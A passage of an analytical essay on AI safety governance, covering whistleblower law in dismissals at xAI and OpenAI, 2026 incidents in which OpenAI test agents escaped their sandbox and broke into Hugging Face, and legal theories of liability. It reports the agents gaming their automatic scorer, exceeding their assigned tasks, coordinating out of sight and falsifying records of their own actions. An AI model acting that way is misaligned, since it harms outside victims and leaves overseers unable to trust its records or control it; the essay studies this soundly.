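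Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court in 2026. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports his claim that his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. Kim says Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba defied him. According to Mint's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired for raising safety concerns*, Kim also alleges that Ba once told him "AI will kill us all anyway" and misrepresented a model to avoid tests required in the European Union. The companies did not immediately respond to reporters, so only Kim's allegations are public.

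Kim's complaint also shows how a lawyer can deal with the gap in whistleblower law. He says he warned repeatedly that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. This presents a warning about danger as a warning about lawbreaking, which section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code may protect. The companies could answer that he was predicting violations, not reporting them. The alleged evasion of European tests is more concrete, but section 1102.5 refers to federal, state and local law, so that allegation may not help him much.

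### What each side would have to prove

When an employee has no direct evidence of retaliation, American courts often use a three-step method from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). She first shows that she did something the law protects, that her employer punished her, and that the two appear to be connected. The employer then has to offer a lawful reason, but doesn't have to prove it. Finally, she has to persuade the court that this reason is a pretext, which can be difficult because the employer holds most of the evidence.

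Section 1102.5 claims follow a test that favors the employee. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that she only has to show that her disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act uses much the same test. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an employee suing under the Act doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

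The law uses this test to handle mixed motives. Suppose a statute had protected the engineer's memo, and two weeks later the company dismissed her for copying test logs to her home computer. She did copy them, but her manager's messages show that he was furious about the memo and wanted her gone. She has probably shown that the memo contributed. The company now needs to show how it treated others who copied files. If it had caught five of them in two years and dismissed all five, none of whom had ever raised a concern, it has a strong defense. If it had only warned four of them, it will probably lose, even though her breach was the same.

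None of this helps an employee whose disclosure the law doesn't protect. The company can give a false reason for the dismissal without violating whistleblower law, because the true reason isn't illegal either. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Nolan quotes, knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organizations, and he thinks there probably shouldn't be one. He declined to judge whether OpenAI had acted rightly. The three might do better to rely on what they said inside the company, such as Korbak's complaint that METR would get too little access. They would still have to show that they were reporting a suspected violation or a danger that California's AI statute, SB 53, covers.

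Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks OpenAI's reasons for the three dismissals were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though all three meetings took place at the same moment. The argument is weaker than it looks, since three people can break three different rules, and a security team might well hold simultaneous meetings so that nobody can warn the others.

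Courts are more suspicious when an employer changes its explanation for dismissing one person. Wang's account fits that pattern better, since she says OpenAI gave her a reason that its spokeswoman then played down. Even then, the Supreme Court held in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000) that a jury may infer an illegal motive from a false explanation but doesn't have to.

Both sides also withhold information that an outsider would need to judge the dispute. A company avoids describing an employee's misconduct because doing so might invade her privacy, reveal a trade secret or give her lawyers something to use. The employee usually still owes the company confidentiality, so she can't publish the disputed document to show that it was harmless. Because Korbak's disappearing messages were deleted, he can't produce them to prove that they contained no secrets, and OpenAI may be unable to prove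 that they did.

A lawsuit can bring out some of the evidence. Judges can order a company to hand over its records while keeping trade secrets from the public. In California, a company that defends itself by pointing to its own investigation generally has to disclose that investigation, even if lawyers ran it and would otherwise claim legal privilege. But many American employers require employees to take disputes to private arbitration, and lawsuits often end in confidential settlements.

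### OpenAI's reasons for guarding its designs

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to look for the leaker. Model designs may decide which company wins a very expensive race, and employees promise to protect them. Anthropic, which is not involved in this dispute, has agreed to give METR staff access similar to an employee's. Yet it too excludes model architectures from what its employees should share with METR, because it considers the risk of a leak high, Hindustan Times reports.

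Keeping a design secret can also be a safety measure. If a new architecture makes models stronger but harder to monitor, a leak lets other companies copy it, and a company that had held back may feel forced to follow. The three researchers feared this kind of race. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the article in The Information had undermined their work to get companies to agree to limits. That gives them a plausible reason not to have leaked, but it also means they accept that the leak did harm. Aschenbrenner's memo also called for tighter secrecy, so critics can't treat OpenAI's secrecy as merely commercial.

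The objection to disappearing messages has merit too. They can hide who decided what, as the missing notes did at General Motors, and some of the messages in this case concerned an official investigation while Congress was asking OpenAI about the attack. A company can reasonably require its staff to keep records of such work, even though disappearing messages limit the damage if somebody steals a phone and Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. The request to see personal phones was not obviously improper either. California restricts employers' demands for private messages but lets them ask for those they reasonably believe are relevant to a misconduct investigation.

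Raising a concern cannot excuse every breach of policy, because anyone who expected to lose her job could then protect herself by raising one first. Even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's policy for nuclear plants lets employers dismiss people for misconduct unrelated to the concerns they raised.

OpenAI's tolerance of other critics counts in its favor. According to the researchers' own letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition to pace AI development, so if OpenAI wanted to punish dissent in general, it left hundreds of people alone. Zvi records a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. A suspicious reader could answer that OpenAI targeted these three because they were unusually effective, since between them they had worked on the petition, the METR investigation and the agreement on monitorability. The public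 evidence is consistent with either explanation.

OpenAI's silence is also poor evidence, because a company may decide it is better off saying nothing whether or not it had a good reason for a dismissal. Zvi mostly sympathizes with the researchers but accepts that OpenAI may have legal, ethical and practical reasons to say little. He adds that the company looked worse after Aschenbrenner revealed what it had told him.

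### The effect on the remaining staff

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. Zvi noticed that current employees had said nothing about the dismissals in public, but their silence could be due to fear, loyalty or legal advice.

Dismissals like these can make OpenAI's models less safe even when they are justified. Suppose the company had proof that one of the three gave away a secret design. Colleagues who hadn't seen the proof would know only that people who talked to METR and Redwood Research had lost their jobs, and the safest response would be to avoid both organizations. Outside assessors would then learn less, because they depend on staff to explain what the documents leave out. An HR investigator who asks only whether an employee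 broke a rule will not consider this effect on safety.

OpenAI could reduce the harm without rehiring anyone or revealing private details. It could publish the written rules the researchers asked for, with examples of what staff may tell an assessor and on which app. It could also follow the NRC's advice and tell colleagues, as far as privacy allows, why management acted. OpenAI's leaders repeated that they welcome criticism, but they did not describe the conduct they punished, so employees still can't tell what to avoid.

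OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, though the researchers had feared it would use the dismissals to end its work with such assessors. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, all three researchers still regard the terms as a retreat from what Altman had promised.

### What an outsider would need to know

To classify a dismissal like this one, an outsider has to know what the employee did, why the company acted, and whether the danger is real. The table breaks these into questions and gives the publicly available answers for the three researchers.

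| Question | Evidence that could answer it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| What did the employee do? | Messages, documents and access logs | The accounts conflict, and OpenAI has not described the further breach |
| Did a rule forbid it at the time? | Dated policies and any permission from managers | OpenAI calls its policies clear; the researchers say some were still being developed |
| Had the employee raised a concern that the law protects? | The concern, its date and who received it | They say they raised concerns internally; no court has ruled on them |
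| Did the concern influence the people who decided? | Messages among managers, security staff and HR | OpenAI denies it; Balesni believes it did |
| How did the company treat others who did the same? | Past disciplinary records | Nothing, although investigators also questioned other employees |
| Has the company kept to one reason? | Notes of the meetings, public statements and court filings | OpenAI consistently cites sensitive information, but its comment on Wang's access is hard to square with the reason she reports |
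| Is the danger real, and is anyone dealing with it? | Tests by people with no stake in the dispute | Both sides say that models must remain monitorable |

The questions from Congress that Constantin describes cover the researchers' conduct and OpenAI's treatment of other employees, but not who made the decision or what the decision-makers knew about the researchers' concerns. Nobody can judge the motive without that information. OpenAI's own investigators could find it, but the company would then be judging itself. An outside investigator with access to the records could settle most of the questions in the table without publishing any model designs. The argument for an outside investigator would be equally strong at a chemical company.

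Investigating the danger doesn't require answering the other questions first. Koch and his co-authors write that OpenAI's own documentation describes Astra as harder to monitor. Engineers can test how much harder it is, and work out what the company should do about it, without knowing who opened the executive's email.

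## The AI agent incidents of 2026: security breach or new kind of hazard

The fourth premise in the case for treating AI safety as a separate kind of hazard is that AI agents can cause harm no person intended. Until July 2026, people debated this mostly through hypothetical cases. That month, agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's computers, and outside investigators later read much of what the agents had written during the break-in.

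### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which each agent has to break into a practice target. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be closed off from the internet, and disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work in groups. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to customers, accounted for less of it.

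Some of the exercises were accidentally impossible to solve. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave one another messages on a shared internal service. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Agents reached the internet on July 8. Between July 11 and 13, about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they obtained internal credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

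An early article in Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for the answers to their test, and as not knowing that they were hacking. Wijk and colleagues had far better evidence, including some 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. They concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that they joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some falsification, all of it small-scale.

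OpenAI calls the actions unintended, and the investigators found nothing that contradicts this. But they spent only six days at the company, relied on AI tools that they considered often unreliable to get through the large amount of text, and did not examine how OpenAI had handled the incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they wrote that no important information was missing except where they noted it. So the independent evidence about the agents is fairly good, but most of what is known about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI.

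The Hugging Face case therefore supports the premise. However, the premise proves less than it seems to, since most industrial accidents, such as fires and leaks, also cause harm that nobody intended. This accident was unusual because it was a computer break-in, and until recently almost every break-in had a person behind it who meant to get in.

### Anthropic's three cases and the Medicare portal

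OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review the transcripts of its own hacking tests. On July 30, the company announced that its models had gained access to the systems of three outside organizations. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that two of the three had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a "misconfiguration" that had left some test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models they had no internet access.

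That difference affects how to classify the two cases. A model that has been told it is in a closed exercise may mistake a real company's server for part of the exercise, so fixing the connection could remove most of the problem. At OpenAI, the agents got past a barrier and kept going after recognizing that they were outside their task.

OpenAI's agents also accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Koch and his co-authors list this case with others that became public after July, involving a German-language wiki and US government agency websites. Meta and Google also disclosed break-ins by their own models, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026).

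### What OpenAI knew and whom it told

The source for the table is OpenAI's technical report, except for the report to law enforcement, which The Record covered in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents in training runs reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| June 27 | A security alarm goes off during an ExploitGym test | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
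| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal server | OpenAI's incident responders and, a day later, the maker of the server software |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | |
| July 8–13 | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown AI agent | The public and law enforcement |
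| July 19–20 | Another alarm leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack | Hugging Face, on July 20 |
| July 21 | OpenAI says that its models were responsible | The public |

Koch and his co-authors object that OpenAI disclosed the attack only after Hugging Face had announced it. It did, but by its own account it told Hugging Face on the day it linked its agents to the intrusion, and the public a day later. OpenAI was much slower to notice the attack. The agents reached the internet on July 8, and the alarm that started the investigation came eleven days later. By then Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion by itself.

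The earlier signals are more damaging, because OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. The leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know in early July that agents were communicating with one another. One technical team had seen the messages in May and the on-call staff had seen them in June, but the information did not get from these engineers to those leaders. As far as the report shows, no HR officer or lawyer blocked it. A separate channel for safety concerns would have helped only if the engineers had thought the messages were worth reporting.

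OpenAI was less prompt about some later incidents. Koch and his co-authors accuse it of keeping at least one quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. They quote Sam Altman's reply: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." In October, OpenAI admitted in Australia that its response had been "not good enough".

In the investigation after July, OpenAI retained the security firm CrowdStrike to assist its outside counsel. Companies often use this arrangement so that they can claim legal privilege over the findings. But OpenAI also invited Wijk and colleagues in and let them publish, so privilege did not keep the main facts from other companies.

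### The two employees' warnings

A New York Times article by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman made public, on September 29, the warnings about weak monitoring that House Democrats cited in their October letter. Two OpenAI employees had emailed the warnings months before the attack. Executives put the release schedule first, and the employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response. Other newspapers reprinted the article, including The Straits Times, as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), and DT Next, in full, as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

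The reporters saw the messages, so the story is better than hearsay, but they did not name the employees or the executives who answered. They also disclosed that the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. The House Democrats' letter relied on the Times, so it does not independently confirm the story. An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. In the reply the Times printed, he did not address the emails.

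Better monitoring might have helped. Constantin reports that when OpenAI replayed the incident through its new monitors in October, they flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI ran that trial itself on an attack it had already studied, and a known attack is much easier to catch than an unfamiliar one. The result still suggests that the two employees had identified a weakness that mattered.

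### Hacking law needs a hacker

The central offense in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking law, is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that, under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Software can't be a defendant, and according to OpenAI, none of its employees knew that agents were inside Hugging Face.

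Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that reports on the attack would "read like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". He is right about the acts, but a prosecutor would also need to prove that the accused knew what he was doing, as a human employee would have. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under current law. FBI director Kash Patel suggested to Congress that the bureau would concentrate on people who build models to commit crimes, the Los Angeles Times reports.

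The law firm writing in Mondaq suggests that a company could be exposed to liability under a CFAA provision that mentions recklessness if it disabled safeguards while leaving a connection to the outside. However, the provision's wording applies recklessness only to the damage and still requires the access to be intentional.

Elimu Kajunju, an AI governance lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company could plead ignorance, and that after several such incidents the next would be at least "knowing". OpenAI could answer that knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from knowing that one has escaped. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, sets a high standard in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, saying that a company would have to be substantially certain that the crime would occur and go ahead anyway. Kajunju's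 argument would be stronger if a company kept running the same test after repeated escapes.

Companies can still be liable for what their agents do. The headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) sums up a federal appeals court's view as "Your AI Agent Can’t Violate Hacking Law. But You Might." Someone who sends an agent into a system he knows he isn't allowed to enter has the intent the law requires. The gap in the law concerns agents that enter systems nobody sent them into. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, thinks Congress may need to address it. Bailey doubts that an amendment would help much, because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be technology-neutral. An offense of recklessly operating software that breaks into computers would meet that objection, since it would cover a badly written program as well as an AI agent, just as reckless driving covers every kind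 of car.

### Breach notification, negligence and contract

All fifty US states require organizations that lose certain kinds of personal information to notify the people affected. The duty doesn't depend on the intruder's intent, so it applies even without a human hacker. But it falls on the organization that held the data, here Hugging Face. OpenAI, as the source of the intrusion, owed no notice under these laws. The agents also took mostly credentials, code and test data, whose theft often triggers no duty to notify. This matters because two of the three victims in Anthropic's case might never have learned of the break-ins if Anthropic had not told them. Some AI statutes now require developers to report serious incidents themselves.

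Negligence law covers unintended harm, and most of the lawyers AFP interviewed for the Straits Times article thought a civil case was more likely to succeed than a criminal one. The victim has to show that the company owed it a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard, and caused the damage as a result. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, says nobody has written such a standard for agents that escape. Calo thinks the first company to be sued could rely on the lack of precedent, but later ones couldn't. OpenAI's timeline weakens that defense, because its agents had reached the internet in May and taken over a server by July 5.

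The employees' emails could also be evidence. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus predicts that the emails would be "Exhibit One" in any lawsuit and compares them to the scandal over the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car with a dangerous fuel tank. A plaintiff would still have to prove that the missing monitoring would have stopped the attack. OpenAI's October replay, which the company published to reassure people, might help the plaintiff prove this.

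The larger difficulty is the type of damage. Hugging Face presumably spent money on investigators, staff time and rebuilt systems. Many American courts don't let a victim recover purely financial losses through negligence when nobody was hurt and no property was physically damaged. If an agent shut down a hospital's equipment and injured a patient, the patient would have a much stronger negligence claim.

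A contract claim has the advantage that intent hardly matters. A customer who breaks the terms of a service is usually liable even if it did so by accident, and OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer. Most states already bind companies to agreements that their software makes without human review, so courts have some experience attributing a program's acts to its owner. But the agents used other people's accounts, so OpenAI could dispute whether its own agreement applied. A victim who had no contract with OpenAI, such as a Hugging Face user whose private file an agent copied, could not bring this kind of claim.

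Victims have barely tested any of these claims. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said on July 31 that AI companies should be accountable for such mistakes but that his company would not sue for now. California's lawsuit over the attack may produce the first rulings.

### Reading the incidents as security failures

The ordinary explanation is that OpenAI ran a dangerous test in a poorly secured environment, ignored an alarm and resumed too early. Many test runs shared the same login credentials. Human hackers at the security company Hacktron also found a way into OpenAI's systems and told OpenAI in July, according to the Times. OpenAI awarded Hacktron $6,500. Daniel Kokotajlo, who takes the dangers of AI seriously, told the Times that "in some sense, this is an OpenAI-specific problem". He blamed very bad security and sloppy training, but said other companies were not much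 better.

Most of the remedies in OpenAI's report would also be familiar to any security department. They include tighter network access, separate layers of defense, regular testing, better alarms and a central team for incidents. The companies could identify victims and contact them. In Mondaq's *Autonomous Hacking*, a law firm gives similarly conventional advice, telling businesses to track where they use agents, set limits for them, keep records and rehearse their response to an incident.

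The law has also long dealt with harm done by things that can't form criminal intent. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the companies to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. In most American states, the owner is liable for harm the tiger does even if he locked the cage. A court or legislature could adopt the same rule for AI agents that escape, without deciding what the agents intended.

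### Reading them as something else

The early July incident is difficult to explain as an ordinary breach. When OpenAI staff found the compromised server, they took it offline, blocked the weak points, reported the flaw to the software's maker and resumed testing two days later. That would have been a reasonable response to an outside intruder, but the intruder was the company's own model. OpenAI then set the model to work again, and within a day agents had found another way out. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had trained the research model during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet without permission. The model may have learned then that such shortcuts work, and repairing a server would not undo that.

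The falsified transcripts are another difference. Monitoring, the standard remedy, depends on accurate records. Human hackers delete logs too, but these agents tampered with the records their developer used to evaluate them.

METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, they would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the planned remedies address the cause. A security firm normally asks how an intruder got in and what they took, but these researchers would need to understand how a model is trained, and they might need months.

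The companies' conduct also suggests they saw more than a breach. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. In September one of its newest models got past the new safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models, and said on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. After an ordinary hack, a company can resume work once it has removed the attacker and repaired its network, but OpenAI had to decide when it could trust its own product again. The House Democrats asked it to keep the pause until independent oversight is in place.

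Companies rarely pause production after a security breach, but they normally do after finding a product defect. A drug company stops making a contaminated medicine, and a carmaker stops selling a model whose brakes fail. The pauses are therefore good evidence that "security breach" is too narrow a label, and weaker evidence that the hazard belongs in a separate category. There may also have been other reasons for the pauses, since Congress, the press and possible plaintiffs were watching.

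Meta, Google and Anthropic had incidents too, so one company's carelessness is unlikely to explain them all. Either the four companies may have neglected the same precautions as they raced each other, or models may have become good enough at hacking to defeat precautions that used to work. Testing older and newer models in the same sandbox would help distinguish these explanations.

### How far the incidents bear on larger harms

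The damage at Hugging Face was small compared with the harms in the second premise, and a company of OpenAI's size could easily have paid for it. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to prevent the attack, but failed to. This suggests the failure came from hurry and lost information rather than a lack of financial incentive.

Hundreds of agents cooperated for days, across the boundaries of several companies, on something nobody had asked for. If they had been pursuing a task inside a hospital or a power company, they might have done serious damage as a side effect, though this is conjecture. The agents were pursuing a test score, and Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". The tests also ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI believes those safeguards would have detected the attack as unsafe,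 but Wijk and colleagues did not check that claim.

The agents also did not prevent OpenAI from stopping them once it found out. It shut down almost all the work involving that family of models by July 23, four days after the alarm, and found and stopped one remaining version on July 29. The incidents are evidence that current agents can go unnoticed for a while, but not that they could survive a determined attempt to switch them off.

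The incidents also provide little evidence about the yearly chance of a catastrophe. The Times counted a dozen or so incidents at OpenAI alone, which would be enough to estimate how often small incidents happen there. But nobody knows how many small incidents to expect for each large one, or whether small and large incidents have the same causes.

Gabriel Weil's proposal to charge companies extra for smaller accidents requires a victim willing to sue, and Hugging Face was not. The case also illustrates a weakness Weil acknowledged in his plan, because a stronger sandbox could have prevented the attack without making the research model any less likely to cheat.

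## The case for handling AI risk as ordinary risk

People who see the 2026 incidents as security failures often hold the broader view that courts, regulators and company boards can deal with the dangers of AI much as they deal with other dangers. This view needs different evidence from the view that there is no great danger, though the two are easily confused.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia takes the second position. In September 2026 he called the safety fears "made up", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (2026). Nvidia profits enormously from the growth of AI, so Huang has a stake in the question, as do the Nvidia customers who issue the warnings. The same article raises the possibility, labeled as speculation, that strict controls would protect Western companies from the cheap Chinese models that dominate one ranking by use. Huang's position depends entirely on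 a forecast, and four years without a catastrophe are too few to confirm or refute it.

People can favor handling AI risk through existing institutions without believing the risk is small. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% could still think that security engineers, judges and company directors would do more to reduce it than a new department or statute.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

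The fullest defense of the institutional position is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. Some readers took the word to mean harmless, and Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound and partly unpredictable effects.

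In the original essay they distinguish four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products, adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is its wider spread, which may require changes to organizations, customs and laws. Each stage takes time and gives somebody a chance to intervene. Their case on safety relies on roughly four premises:

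1. Benefits and harms arrive when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it.

2. Organizations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

3. Many separate defenses across society (resilience) work better than trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading (nonproliferation).

4. Companies can control AI systems, meaning limit what the systems are able to do, without first achieving alignment, which means giving them goals that match what people want.

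The attack on Hugging Face contradicts the premise about deployment, because most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept this in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

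Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow adoption comes mostly from before 2026. In the guide, they discuss a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI, but much of that use was for tasks such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage recklessness. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it continuous with earlier technologies. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, its slow pace protects a hospital only from its own unwise purchases, not from AI agents that get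 in without permission, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

The evidence on resilience is mixed. Hugging Face's own defenses caught the intrusion before OpenAI noticed it, which is how resilience should work, but two of the three organizations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that existing defenses were sufficient, and in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warn that governments that don't invest heavily in resilience may have to resort to harsher, less effective measures, such as restricting who can have the technology.

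They have changed their minds most about control. In the 2025 guide they wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A year later they call it an unsolved problem that will grow as agents improve, although they think known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This matters for the argument because known methods protect people only if companies use them.

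As a result, they now want lawmakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how the companies govern themselves. They still reject the claim that AI is a separate kind of hazard, but they partly accept the claim that companies handle it badly. Special governance standards for AI companies are also close to separate procedures.

They also think the incidents support their expectation of gradual change, because "rogue" agents were discovered while they were still bad at hiding their traces and far from able to do serious harm. But outsiders learn only about the agents that somebody caught, so the public record would look the same if others had hidden their traces well.

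In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They doubt that even this would produce superintelligence, because many limits on AI lie outside the systems. According to Zvi, recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan. CBS News reports that AI can't yet do it, but that Anthropic has warned it could come before people are ready.

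### The chatbot death suits

At least one lawsuit over a serious harm from AI has already relied on ordinary law rather than a special category. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after becoming obsessed with a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she claimed that the product had a defective design and that the company had failed to warn users about it and had been negligent.

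The company argued that the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle this case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

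In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine blame ChatGPT for his suicide and accuse OpenAI of putting profit ahead of children's safety. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and attributes it partly to his "misuse" of the product (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, 2025). OpenAI's terms of service forbid users to ask about self-harm, and the company says Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it.

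Different legal tests apply to the two arguments. In California, misuse generally defeats a product claim only if the maker couldn't have foreseen it, and an unhappy teenager confiding in a chatbot isn't hard to foresee. The argument about his earlier history may be stronger, because his parents must prove that the design was a substantial cause of his death. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026) still listed the case among the suits against OpenAI in November 2026.

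Other families have used the same legal theories. A state court in San Francisco consolidated about a dozen cases against OpenAI that rest on product liability and consumer law. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and then himself, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge decided only that the suit could proceed alongside the one by his mother's estate. Three more suits followed in October. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that one concerns a 15-year-old boy who died, and that the plaintiffs in the other two say ChatGPT manipulated them into psychosis.

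The companies have since changed their products. After the Raine suit, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, Thubron reports, although it relaxed some other mental health restrictions a month later. Character Technologies ended open-ended chats for minors in November 2025. When another family sued in January 2026, OpenAI said it had kept improving how ChatGPT recognizes distress and directs people to help, as quoted in CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*. Legislators, regulators and reporters were also pressing the companies, so the changes can't be credited to the lawsuits alone.

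These suits show that judges can apply old rules to a new kind of product. But each began after a death or an injury, and each concerns an identifiable victim whose conversations the company had stored. They also concern products on sale. Product liability normally covers what a company sells or distributes, so it might not apply to a research model that escapes during a test.

Another old doctrine, strict liability for abnormally dangerous (or "ultrahazardous") activities, might apply because it doesn't depend on a sale. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, would extend it to advanced AI in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), as Weil would. He concedes that his proposal won't reassure people who fear for human existence, but he thinks it suits a world in which AI models mostly do routine office work and occasionally hack infrastructure. The proposal would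 still leave the judgment-proof problem unsolved.

### Directors' duty to watch for danger

Shareholders can sue directors who neglect risks at their company. Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic are all incorporated in Delaware, where courts have held since the *Caremark* decision of 1996 that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, and must respond to its reports. Proving carelessness is not enough. A shareholder has to show that the directors knowingly failed in this duty, either by making no real attempt to set up such a system or by ignoring its reports.

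*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose from a 2015 listeria outbreak in which three people died after eating Blue Bell ice cream. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but according to the complaint, no board committee dealt with food safety, the directors had no regular time to discuss it, and no rule required managers to tell them about it. Blue Bell pointed out that it was subject to government inspections and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court found this insufficient because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the board needed its own way to monitor it. The court let the suit proceed, and the case later settled for $60 million.

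In 2021 a lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's audit committee oversaw risk in general, but on the facts alleged, no committee was responsible for airplane safety, and employees' safety complaints had no route to the board. According to the complaint, the directors treated the first crash largely as a publicity and litigation problem and did not investigate the airplane. The suit settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with safety expertise and to create an ombudsman's office for some of its employees.

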